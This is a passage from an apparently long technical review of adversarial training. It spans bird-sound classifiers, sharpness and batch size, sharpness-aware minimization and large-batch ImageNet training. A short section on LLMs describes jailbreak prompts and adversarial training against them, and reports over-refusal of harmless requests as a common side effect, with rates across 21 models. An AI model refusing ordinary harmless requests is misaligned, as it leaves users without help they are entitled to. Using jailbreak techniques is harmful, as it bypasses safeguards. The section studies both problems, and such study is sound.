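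The main measure was class mean average precision, or cmAP. For each species, it scores how well the network ranks clips containing that bird above the others, and it then averages over species. A perfect score is 1. Heinrich and colleagues chose the budget on one set of field recordings, with these clean scores:

| Training budget | ConvNeXt, output-space | ConvNeXt, embedding-space | AudioProtoPNet, output-space | AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space |
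|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A budget of 0.1 allows each value in the spectrogram to change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. A budget a hundred times smaller, which barely alters the sound, still produced most of the gain, so the size of the input perturbation cannot explain most of it. The weight perturbations are a plausible alternative explanation, since they are meant to find flatter minima, but Heinrich and colleagues report no run that used them alone.

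They then used a budget of 0.1 on seven other sets of field recordings. The last three columns give a robustness score under ten-step PGD, which is 1 if the attack does no harm and 0.37 if it halves cmAP:

| Network and training | Clean cmAP | Top-1 accuracy | Embedding-space attack, 0.01 | Output-space attack, 0.01 | Output-space attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, standard | 0.38 | 56% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
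| ConvNeXt, embedding-space | 0.39 | 56% | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, output-space | 0.41 | 57% | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, standard | 0.38 | 54% | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space | 0.41 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output-space | 0.42 | 57% | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The gains of 0.03 and 0.04 from output-space training are less than half the gains on the recordings used to choose the budget. They also vary between sets of recordings. AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on noisy recordings from the Amazon but stayed at 0.68 on the set where it already did best. Top-1 accuracy, the share of clips for which the network's first choice is correct, rose by only one to three percentage points on average, and ConvNeXt's top-1 accuracy fell from 61% to 53% on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada.

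Heinrich and colleagues found that adversarial training tended to help more where the shift from training to test data was larger. The rank correlation was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The networks gained little robustness to strong attacks. They were trained with a budget of 0.1, but an output-space attack with half that budget reduced their scores to almost nothing. This resembles the results of one-step training on photographs. Clean and robust scores rose together, but robustness was so low that the result hardly tests the trade-off seen in highly robust image classifiers.

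### Training against harmful prompts

Large language models also face attacks made of real text. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that work, corresponds to robust error. It is easy to reduce by making the model less useful, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success of zero, much like the classifier that always answers "positive".

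*Command-V* (2025) reports training a small set of extra weights on 10,000 adversarially worded prompts, some harmful and some harmless. By the end of training, attack success on Llama 3.2 3B had fallen from 31.3% to 12.2%, though an earlier checkpoint had reached 5.7%.

The main known drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences against jailbreaks often cause severe over-refusal, and that models fail to separate these harmless requests from malicious ones internally. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that pairs harmful requests with refusals, because the harmful requests also contain harmless wording. If many of them begin "write a story in which", a model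 may learn to refuse stories. Xue and colleagues accounted for this wording during fine-tuning and got a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

Over-refusal does not seem to be an unavoidable side effect of safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). But the models differ in much more than their safety training, and with only 21 of them the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Safety training could therefore increase over-refusal within each model without this comparison showing it. It would be better to train one model with and without adversarial prompts, then compare the two versions' over-refusal rates and their scores on ordinary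 benchmarks. The benchmarks are needed because refusal counts alone don't show whether such training makes a model less capable.

### What the gains have in common

In all the successful cases on text and sound, the network had already learned useful features before the perturbations began. FreeLB, SMART, NEFTune and the bird-sound study fine-tuned existing models, and when ALUM trained BERT from scratch, it added perturbations only after half a million ordinary steps. The perturbations were also small. However, the text experiments were done between 2019 and 2023 on models far weaker than current ones, which may have less to gain.

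Scarce task data made the gains larger but was not necessary for them. ALUM improved results on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and STS-B improved much less than CoLA despite having fewer examples. On the small tasks, other methods of limiting overfitting worked about as well as adversarial training.

Training against jailbreaks starts from a pre-trained model too, but the attacker is not limited to small changes and can rewrite the whole prompt. A harmless request can also share most of its words with a harmful one, so the model cannot simply learn to give the same answer to all similar prompts.

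## Batch size, curvature and robustness: the Berkeley experiments of 2018

In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that large batches led training into sharp minima, while adversarial training led it into flatter ones. This suggested why adversarial training might be particularly useful with large batches. If sharpness is why large-batch networks do worse on test images, adversarial training should recover some of the lost accuracy. Yao and colleagues presented the measurements in *Hessian-based Analysis*, and mostly the same team based a training method on them in a second paper.

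### Measuring the steepest direction

They measured sharpness by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they found by power iteration:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per weight, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss, and multiply it by v to get a single number, g·v.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the weights. Because v is fixed, the result is the Hessian times v.
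4. Scale the result to length 1, use it as the new v, and repeat.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the part along the first doubles relative to the other in every round, so it grows about 1,000-fold relative to the other after ten rounds. Once v has settled, the length of the Hessian times v is the top eigenvalue. One round takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

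Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at eight batch sizes, using only unaltered images and no weight decay or dropout. Every run continued until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, and every network classified all its training images correctly. They then attacked the test images with FGSM and a budget of 0.02, which is about 5 on the 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

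| Batch size | Top eigenvalue, training loss | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7% | 30.4% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3% | 32.6% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.8% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.5% | 20.0% |
| 512 | 16.9 | 79.3% | 12.9% |
| 1,024 | 51.7 | 78.5% | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 80.2 | 77.3% | 3.8% |

As batch size increased from 64 to 2,048, the eigenvalue rose about a hundredfold and accuracy under attack fell by almost 29 points. Clean accuracy was the same at both of these sizes and slightly higher in between. These results link sharpness to poor robustness but are evidence against the idea that sharp minima lower clean accuracy.

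The pattern was similar in other experiments. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 64 to 2,048 increased the eigenvalue from 0.5 to 44 and lowered accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.2 from 53% to 19%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 also became sharper and less robust as the batch size grew from 64 to 256. The paper's figures for batch size 512 are probably a copying error, since the eigenvalue and all the test accuracies are identical to those for 256.

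Yao and colleagues point out that the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights need not be related to robustness to changes in the image. In the simplest regression, with loss (θx − y)², the curvature is 2x² with respect to the weight θ and 2θ² with respect to the input x, so neither can be inferred from the other. They also measured the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the image, and neither tracked robustness. Both were lower at batch size 512 than at 32, yet accuracy under attack was 18 points worse. They suggest that large batches may produce less stable decision boundaries, but they did not test this.

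### Adversarial training and flatter minima

Yao and colleagues kept the batch size fixed to see how adversarial training changes curvature. They trained networks on clean images for 100 epochs, then on adversarial images for five more epochs on MNIST and ten more on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with five attacks, two of which used second derivatives of the loss. The top eigenvalues were noticeably smaller after adversarial training.

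On MNIST, training on FGSM images raised clean accuracy from 99.32% to 99.49%, a difference of 17 images in 10,000 that could be chance. Training on two of the other attacks gave similar small gains, and training on another two lowered accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, a flatter minimum came with a large loss of clean accuracy. FGSM training lowered it from 79.5% to 71.8%, and training on the other attacks lowered it to between 63.5% and 74.3%.

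The robustness figures from this experiment are probably too high. Accuracy on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 rose from 15% to 63%, but Yao and colleagues had computed those images against the original network. Accuracy would have been lower on images computed against the newly trained network.

The learning rate may account for part of the flattening. It halved every five epochs during the first 100 epochs, ending about 500,000 times smaller than it started, and the weights had practically stopped changing. Adversarial training then began at the original rate of 0.01. High learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima even without adversarial images, and the paper has no comparison with extra epochs of clean training at the same rate. But Yao and colleagues also tracked the eigenvalue during training and again found lower values with adversarial images, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain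 all of the flattening.

### A preliminary test with the whole data set in one batch

An appendix to *Hessian-based Analysis* contains an early direct comparison of adversarial and standard training at several large batch sizes. It uses the same small CIFAR-10 network, and its measure is clean accuracy:

| Batch size | Standard training | With linear scaling of the learning rate | Adversarial training | Gain over standard |
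|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 75.6% | 75.2% | 76.1% | +0.5 |
| 10,000 | 75.6% | 10.0% | 76.0% | +0.4 |
| 25,000 | 70.2% | 10.0% | 74.1% | +3.9 |
| 50,000 | 55.2% | 10.0% | 71.2% | +15.9 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that adversarial training helps more as the batch grows. The first two gains are within sampling error for 10,000 test images, but the last two are far too large to be due to chance.

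The standard runs are a weak comparison, however. The largest batch is the whole training set, so the network gets one update per epoch. The fall in accuracy to 55.2% suggests that the network was undertrained. Scaling the learning rate linearly with batch size is meant to compensate for this, but it made training diverge at batch sizes of 10,000 and above, leaving accuracy at the 10% expected from guessing. The table has no results for learning rates between the original and scaled values, where a well-tuned baseline would probably lie.

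Apart from any effect on sharpness, adversarial images could help an undertrained network because they raise the loss and usually the gradient, so each update moves the weights further, much as a higher learning rate would. Yao and colleagues call the result preliminary and write that more extensive tests are needed to claim an advantage for adversarial training. The best result for adversarial training in this table was below the 77% to 79% that the same network had scored with small batches and clean images.

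### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

The main experiment has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues trained all batch sizes "under the same conditions", so the learning rate stayed the same while the batch size increased 128-fold. This made the small-batch updates much noisier than the large-batch ones. The variance of an update's random part is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. Moving the weights a given distance along a steady slope takes about 1/η updates, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to η/B. Raising B alone reduces this variance, but raising η by the same factor keeps it constant.

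Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) compared the two approaches in a workshop paper, *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*. They trained on unaltered images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In one series they kept the learning rate at 0.01. In another they fixed the ratio of learning rate to batch size at 0.00015625, which gives a rate of 0.01 at batch size 64 and 0.32 at 2,048.

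With the original Berkeley settings, they reproduced the fall in accuracy under FGSM as the batch grew, although their accuracy values differed. When they kept the ratio fixed, the fall largely disappeared, and clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and the top eigenvalue all stayed roughly constant across batch sizes. Much of the apparent effect of batch size on robustness therefore came from not adjusting the learning rate as the batch grew.

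Kamath and colleagues also found a case that contradicts the link between curvature and robustness. When they trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed learning rate, a larger batch raised both the top eigenvalue and accuracy under FGSM and PGD. All their networks and data sets were small, so the results do not show at what scale the constant ratio stops working. It eventually fails on larger problems, as linear scaling did for ResNet-50 at batch sizes above 8,192.

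Small batches can make networks more robust, but they also slow training. *Reducing Adversarial Vulnerability through Adaptive Training Batch Size* reports that reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 improved the robustness of networks without batch normalization, but training a ResNet-56 could take up to ten times as long. The paper proposes starting with small batches and gradually enlarging them.

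### ABSA: enlarging the batch as curvature falls

In *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) at Berkeley increased the batch size during training to speed it up. They reasoned that a network needs noisy updates in a sharp region but not in a flat one. Their adaptive batch size method, ABS, computes the top eigenvalue at the end of each epoch. It doubles both the batch size and the learning rate, up to a maximum batch size, if the eigenvalue has fallen to less than half its last recorded value or if ten epochs have passed since the last increase.

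ABSA is the same method with adversarial images added to discourage sharp minima. At first, FGSM images with a budget of 0.005 make up 20% of each batch. This share halves every time the batch size doubles, and is set to zero from a chosen epoch onwards. On ImageNet, the batch grew from 256 to 16,384 and the share fell from 20% to about 0.3%, so the number of adversarial images per update stayed at about 51. They made up at most 3% of all training images. If adversarial images are meant to counter the effects of large batches, this schedule uses the smallest share of them when the batch is largest.

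The batch sizes that Yao and colleagues report are also maximums. SqueezeNext, a small, efficient image network, needed 24,361 updates on CIFAR-10 with a maximum batch of 16,384. A constant batch of that size would have needed only 610 updates, so the average batch in the ABSA run was about 410 images. On ImageNet the average was about 1,700, far below the constant batches of up to 96,000 images that another team later used for ResNet-50.

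Comparing ABSA with ABS isolates the adversarial images as far as these experiments allow. The differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Network and data | Maximum batch sizes | Ordinary augmentation | Range of ABSA minus ABS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNext, CIFAR-10 | 256–16,384 | yes | −0.5 to +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Double-width SqueezeNext, CIFAR-10 | 256–4,096 | yes | −0.1 to +0.3 | +0.1 |
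| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 256–2,048 | yes | −0.4 to +3.7 | +1.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 640–16,000 | no | +0.7 to +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Wide ResNet-16-4, CIFAR-10 | 640–16,000 | no | +0.7 to +1.6 | +1.1 |
| AlexNet-like network, SVHN | 512–131,072 | no | +0.1 to +0.3 | +0.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 16,384 | yes | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The paper claims gains of up to 1% and cites the wide ResNet's results. Those gains are real when measured against ABS, and sometimes larger than claimed. But Yao and colleagues trained that network, like ResNet-20, without the usual random cropping and flipping. Both scored below 90% on CIFAR-10, while the two SqueezeNexts, trained with augmentation, scored about 92% and 93% and gained almost nothing from the adversarial images. Adversarial images probably gave the networks without augmentation some of the benefit that cropping and flipping normally provide. Chiang and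 colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers, whose gains were much smaller when augmentation was strong. The wide ResNet's gain also had no clear trend with batch size. It was 1.2 points at a maximum batch of 640, 0.7 at 5,120 and 1.6 at 16,000.

CIFAR-100 is the exception, because that ResNet-18 was trained with augmentation. ABSA was 0.4 points worse than ABS at a maximum batch of 256, but 2.7 points better at 1,024 and 3.7 points better at 2,048. Most of the advantage at the larger sizes comes from unusually poor results for ABS, which fell to 64.7% at 2,048. ABSA reached 68.4% at that size, half a point more than the 67.9% from standard training with a constant batch of 2,048 and a linearly scaled learning rate.

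On ImageNet, ResNet-18 scored 70.24% with ABSA, 70.15% with ABS and 70.46% with standard training at a batch size of 256. These differences are within sampling error. ABS and ABSA each used only 66,393 updates, compared with 450,000 for standard training. Growing the batch therefore greatly reduced the number of updates with no clear loss of accuracy, but ABS achieved this without adversarial images. Training with ABSA took 29,475 seconds instead of 125,073, including the 9% of its time spent measuring the curvature.

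Adversarial images can also change ABSA's results indirectly, because they alter the eigenvalue that determines when the batch grows. As a result, ABS and ABSA rarely follow the same schedule. In the CIFAR-100 run with a maximum batch of 2,048, ABS made 25,180 updates and ABSA made 12,103. The numbers of updates match only in the ImageNet comparison, where the results differed by 0.09 points.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not accuracy

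The case for using adversarial training to recover the accuracy lost with large batches depends on sharpness causing that loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that the usual measures of sharpness are partly arbitrary. The argument applies to networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

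Take a network with one unit and two weights, a and b, which multiplies a positive input by a and then by b. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero error and the same output for every input. At any such minimum the top eigenvalue of the Hessian is

$$\lambda_{\max} = 2\,(a^2 + b^2),$$

which is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the top eigenvalue as large as one likes. Since the network's predictions do not change, neither does its test accuracy.

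Yao and colleagues replied that such rescaling does not happen when the same network is trained with only settings such as batch size changed. Their reply is reasonable, because nothing in ordinary training favors multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10. The possibility of rescaling rules out the claim that a sharp minimum must generalize badly, but sharpness could still be a useful predictor of generalization among networks that people actually train.

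### Why larger batches end in sharper places

Later work found a simpler reason for the rising eigenvalues in the Berkeley table. Suppose that training on the full data set is a distance s from a minimum with curvature λ. The gradient is λs, so one step with learning rate η changes the distance to

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,s.$$

The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. At a curvature of 250, each step would overshoot the minimum and land 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Full-batch training therefore cannot settle where the curvature is well above 2/η, and in practice the top eigenvalue tends to rise until it hovers around that value.

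With smaller batches, sharpness (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian for the whole data set) usually stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles at 2/η instead. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the gap between small-batch and full-batch sharpness closes as the batch approaches the size of the data set. At a fixed learning rate, larger batches therefore allow sharper minima, whether or not sharpness affects test accuracy.

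The same limit can explain the flat curves that Kamath and colleagues found. They kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, so the learning rate at batch size 2,048 is 0.32, which lowers the limit from 200 to about 6. The formula is only a rough guide to the Berkeley runs because they used momentum and a shrinking learning rate. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns that the full-data eigenvalue alone can be misleading in mini-batch training, since each update uses the loss on a different sample.

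### Flatter networks are not reliably more accurate

If learning rate and batch size determine sharpness, researchers can vary them to change sharpness and see whether accuracy changes too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) did this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, training VGG-11, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy so that large-batch runs would not be less fully trained than small-batch runs.

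At a batch size of 100, higher learning rates lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the sharpness account predicts. At 5,000, they still lowered the eigenvalue, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. The accuracy benefit faded gradually at the sizes in between. When Kaur and colleagues raised the batch size and learning rate together within the small-batch range, the eigenvalue fell but test accuracy stayed about the same. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with nearly equal eigenvalues.

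These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because Kaur and colleagues changed the sharpness themselves. But they cover only one measure of sharpness, the top eigenvalue, so someone could still argue that a better measure would predict accuracy.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested that possibility in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Their main measure, adaptive sharpness, is how much the loss can rise when each weight changes by no more than a fixed fraction of its own size. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change this measure, so the rescaling objection doesn't apply. To find the worst change, they used a version of PGD from AutoAttack, applied to the weights instead of the image.

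Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularization and augmentation. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings could go with either better or worse accuracy. They note that earlier evidence for sharpness as a predictor of test error came mostly from small data sets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In several of their comparisons, sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) found this too for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

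Recent papers still disagree about how far flat minima should be preferred. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes strong empirical and theoretical support for preferring them, but reports synthetic problems that both sharp and flat networks solve perfectly. Sharpness may depend more on how complicated a decision boundary the problem requires than on how well the network has learned the problem.

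### Perturbing the weights instead of the images

The best practical argument for flat minima is a training method that looks for them and often improves accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \rho} L(w + v).$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the change v applied to the weights instead of the image. At a minimum of the loss, the inner maximum exceeds the ordinary loss by about ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue, so the method should favour flat regions. In practice, SAM takes one step of length ρ up the gradient, computes a second gradient there, then returns to the original weights and updates them with that second gradient. Like FGSM training, it must compute two gradients in sequence.

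Kaur and colleagues found that at a batch size of 100, a larger ρ in SAM lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. At 5,000, it also lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. This is evidence against the idea that large batches lose accuracy because they end in sharp minima, since SAM should then help most with large batches.

SAM's benefit may depend on the number of images used to compute each uphill step. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025) describes how several teams had observed that accuracy improves when a batch is split into groups of m images and each group gets its own uphill step, with smaller groups working better. A single uphill step computed from the whole data set, which is the version that matches the formula, gives little or no gain.

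They explain this with a simplified form of SAM that does not rescale the gradient to a fixed length. On average, it behaves like gradient descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2 + \frac{\rho}{2m}\,\text{tr}\,V(w),$$

where tr V measures how much the gradients of individual training examples differ from one another. Near a minimum it is roughly the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The last term is 128 times as strong with groups of 32 as with groups of 4,096. When many processors share a large batch, each normally computes the uphill step from its own images, so m can stay small however large the total batch is.

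*VASSO* (2025) disputes this explanation. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gradient variance did not account for the advantage of small groups, and the paper argues that the advantage may not be universal. Either way, SAM's success does not establish that flatness itself improves accuracy, because the version closest to SAM's stated goal works worst.

### SAM with large batches

Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested SAM on ImageNet at much larger batch sizes. Their method, LookSAM, splits SAM's second gradient into a part along the ordinary gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part changes slowly, so LookSAM reduces the extra computation by calculating it only every fifth update and reusing it in between. For ViT-B/16 with a batch of 4,096, an epoch took 70.5 seconds with LookSAM, 103.1 with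 SAM and 59.7 with standard training. *EMASAM* (2026) eliminates the extra gradient computation by using a moving average to guide the uphill step.

A second version, Look-LayerSAM, gives each layer an uphill step suited to the size of its weights and gradient, as LARS does for the downhill step. All the runs in the comparison lasted 300 epochs and used LAMB, an optimiser that applies the same layer-wise idea to Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent:

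| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 74.6% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| LAMB with SAM | 78.6% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| LAMB with LookSAM | 78.9% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| LAMB with Look-LayerSAM | 80.3% | 79.5% | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| *Gain from SAM* | +4.0 | +4.0 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| *Gain from Look-LayerSAM* | +5.7 | +5.2 | +4.0 | +4.7 |

SAM and Look-LayerSAM raised accuracy at every batch size, but their gains shrank between 4K and 32K. Over that range, accuracy fell by 2.2 points with LAMB alone, 3.5 with SAM and 3.2 with Look-LayerSAM, so neither method reduced the drop. This fits the explanation based on too few updates better than the one based on sharpness, because networks trained at 32K received an eighth as many updates as those trained at 4K.

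The number of images per chip probably does not explain the shrinking gain. In their timing runs, Liu and colleagues used 128 chips for the 4K batch and 1,024 for the 32K batch, so each chip had 32 images in both cases. If each chip computed its own uphill step, every step used 32 images at both batch sizes. The learning rate is a more likely cause, because Liu and colleagues scaled it by the linear rule instead of tuning it at each batch size.

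At a batch size of 64K, LAMB alone reached 68.1% and Look-LayerSAM reached 72.0%. Adding two common forms of augmentation, randomly distorting images and blending pairs of them, raised Look-LayerSAM to 75.6%. Augmentation added 3.6 points, nearly as much as the 3.9 points from perturbing the weights, and did not require computing a second gradient.

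## ResNet-50 trained with batches of up to 96,000 images

In the Berkeley team's ImageNet experiment, the batch grew during training and averaged only about 1,700 images. Liu and colleagues kept the batch size constant during training and tested sizes up to 96K. Their paper, *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, reports ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet at seven batch sizes, with and without adversarial images in training. The adversarial images raised accuracy at every size, by 0.5 points at 1K and 1.0 points at 96K. These are the most direct results so far on whether the gain grows with batch size.

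Every run lasted 90 epochs and used LARS. The adversarial runs used AdvProp's loss and split batch normalization, with a one-step PGD attack from a random starting point. The team aimed for 75.9% clean accuracy, the level that MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed, sets for ResNet-50.

### Why more processors cannot hide the attack

Adding processors shortens each update until every processor has too few images for further division to help. A one-step attack doubles the minimum time per update, because the network cannot train on an altered image until the attack has produced it, and the attack normally has to wait for the latest weights. If one gradient computation takes at least 0.1 seconds, however many processors share it, 1,000 updates take at least 100 seconds with standard training and at least 200 seconds with the attack.

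Running the two computations in sequence is a serious drawback for large-batch training, whose whole purpose is to save time. Liu and colleagues call this ordinary version distributed adversarial learning, or DisAdv.

### Attacking with weights one update old

Their alternative, concurrent adversarial learning (ConAdv), prepares each batch's adversarial images one update early. While some processors compute the weight gradient for batch 500, others use the same weights to generate adversarial images for batch 501. These images are ready when update 501 begins, but they target weights that are one update old.

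If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch for update t and x̂ is the adversarial version of image x, the two computations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_t}\big[L(\theta_t;\, x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_t}\big[L(\theta_t;\, \hat x(\theta_{t-1}), y)\big]\Big), \\
\hat x(\theta_t) &= x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta_t;\, x, y) \quad\text{for } x \in \mathcal{B}_{t+1}.
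\end{aligned}$$

Both lines need only the current weights and existing images, so they can run at the same time. The plus sign printed before η/2 in the paper must be a misprint, because it would make training increase the loss. The second line is also simplified and omits the attack's random start and the perturbation budget.

Although ConAdv removes the waiting, each update still takes about three times as much computation as in standard training, as it does in AdvProp with a one-step attack. ConAdv can therefore match the speed of standard training only with extra processors.

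### How far off a stale attack can be

An attack on old weights may miss the worst perturbation for the new ones. Liu and colleagues derived a limit on the difference. Let x*(θ) be the worst allowed version of an image for weights θ, and let τ be the delay in updates, which is 1 in all their experiments. Then

$$\big\lVert x^*(\theta_t) - x^*(\theta_{t-\tau})\big\rVert \le \frac{L_{x\theta}}{\mu}\,\eta\,\tau\,M.$$

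M is the maximum size of the weight gradient, so τ updates move the weights by at most ητM. The constant L_xθ limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the image can change as the weights move. The constant μ is the minimum downward curvature of the loss within the budget.

A single-pixel example shows why μ is in the denominator. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ raises the loss by gδ − μδ²/2, which is highest at δ = g/μ. With g = 1 and μ = 2, the worst change is 0.5. If a weight update raises g to 1.1, the worst change becomes 0.55. This shift equals the increase in g divided by μ, so the worst change moves less when the loss curves more sharply.

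The bound requires the loss to curve downward everywhere within the budget, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. The linear approximation behind FGSM has no curvature, so the worst value for each pixel is always at one edge of the budget and jumps to the opposite edge when the slope changes sign. The bound is more useful for identifying which factors matter, including the learning rate η. Large-batch training takes long steps, so a delay of one update should do more harm there than in small-batch training.

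Liu and colleagues also prove that ConAdv converges. As the number of updates grows, the average squared gradient falls towards a floor that depends on the delay and on how precisely the attack finds the worst image. The proof covers the training loss, not accuracy on new images.

The delay seems harmless in practice, since ConAdv and DisAdv had the same accuracy, to one decimal place, at all seven batch sizes. Separate training runs usually differ more than this, and the paper does not explain the close agreement.

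### Training times

Liu and colleagues trained on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and reported these times for the full 90 epochs:

| Method | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1,194 s | 622 s | not reported |
| DisAdv | 1,657 s | 1,191 s | 592 s |
| ConAdv | 1,277 s | 677 s | 227 s |

At a batch size of 32K, DisAdv nearly doubled the training time, while ConAdv added only 9%. A separate test spread a batch of 2K over so many processors that dividing it further would not have helped. DisAdv processed 36.1 images per millisecond, ConAdv 71.3 and standard training 75.7. These results match the theory well.

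Running the two steps at the same time cannot by itself explain ConAdv's time of 227 seconds at a batch size of 64K. Two simultaneous steps take as long as the slower one, which is at least half the time they take in sequence. On the same hardware, ConAdv should therefore have needed at least 296 seconds, half of DisAdv's 592. Either that run used more processors or the number is wrong.

The 96K batch has no measured training time because the team had too few machines to measure the maximum speed. A processor can work through a large batch in smaller pieces, which is how You and colleagues emulated batches of 16K and 32K in the original LARS experiments on AlexNet. Accuracy at 96K can be measured this way, but the time saved, the only reason to use such a large batch, remains an estimate.

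### Accuracy from 1K to 96K

Liu and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, the fixed set of image alterations used in the EfficientNet experiments with AdvProp. These are the clean accuracies at each batch size, with the gains over standard training in percentage points:

| Training | 1K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
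| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| DisAdv and ConAdv (identical) | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| ConAdv with AutoAugment | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| *Gain from AutoAugment* | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| *Gain from ConAdv* | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| *Gain from both* | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

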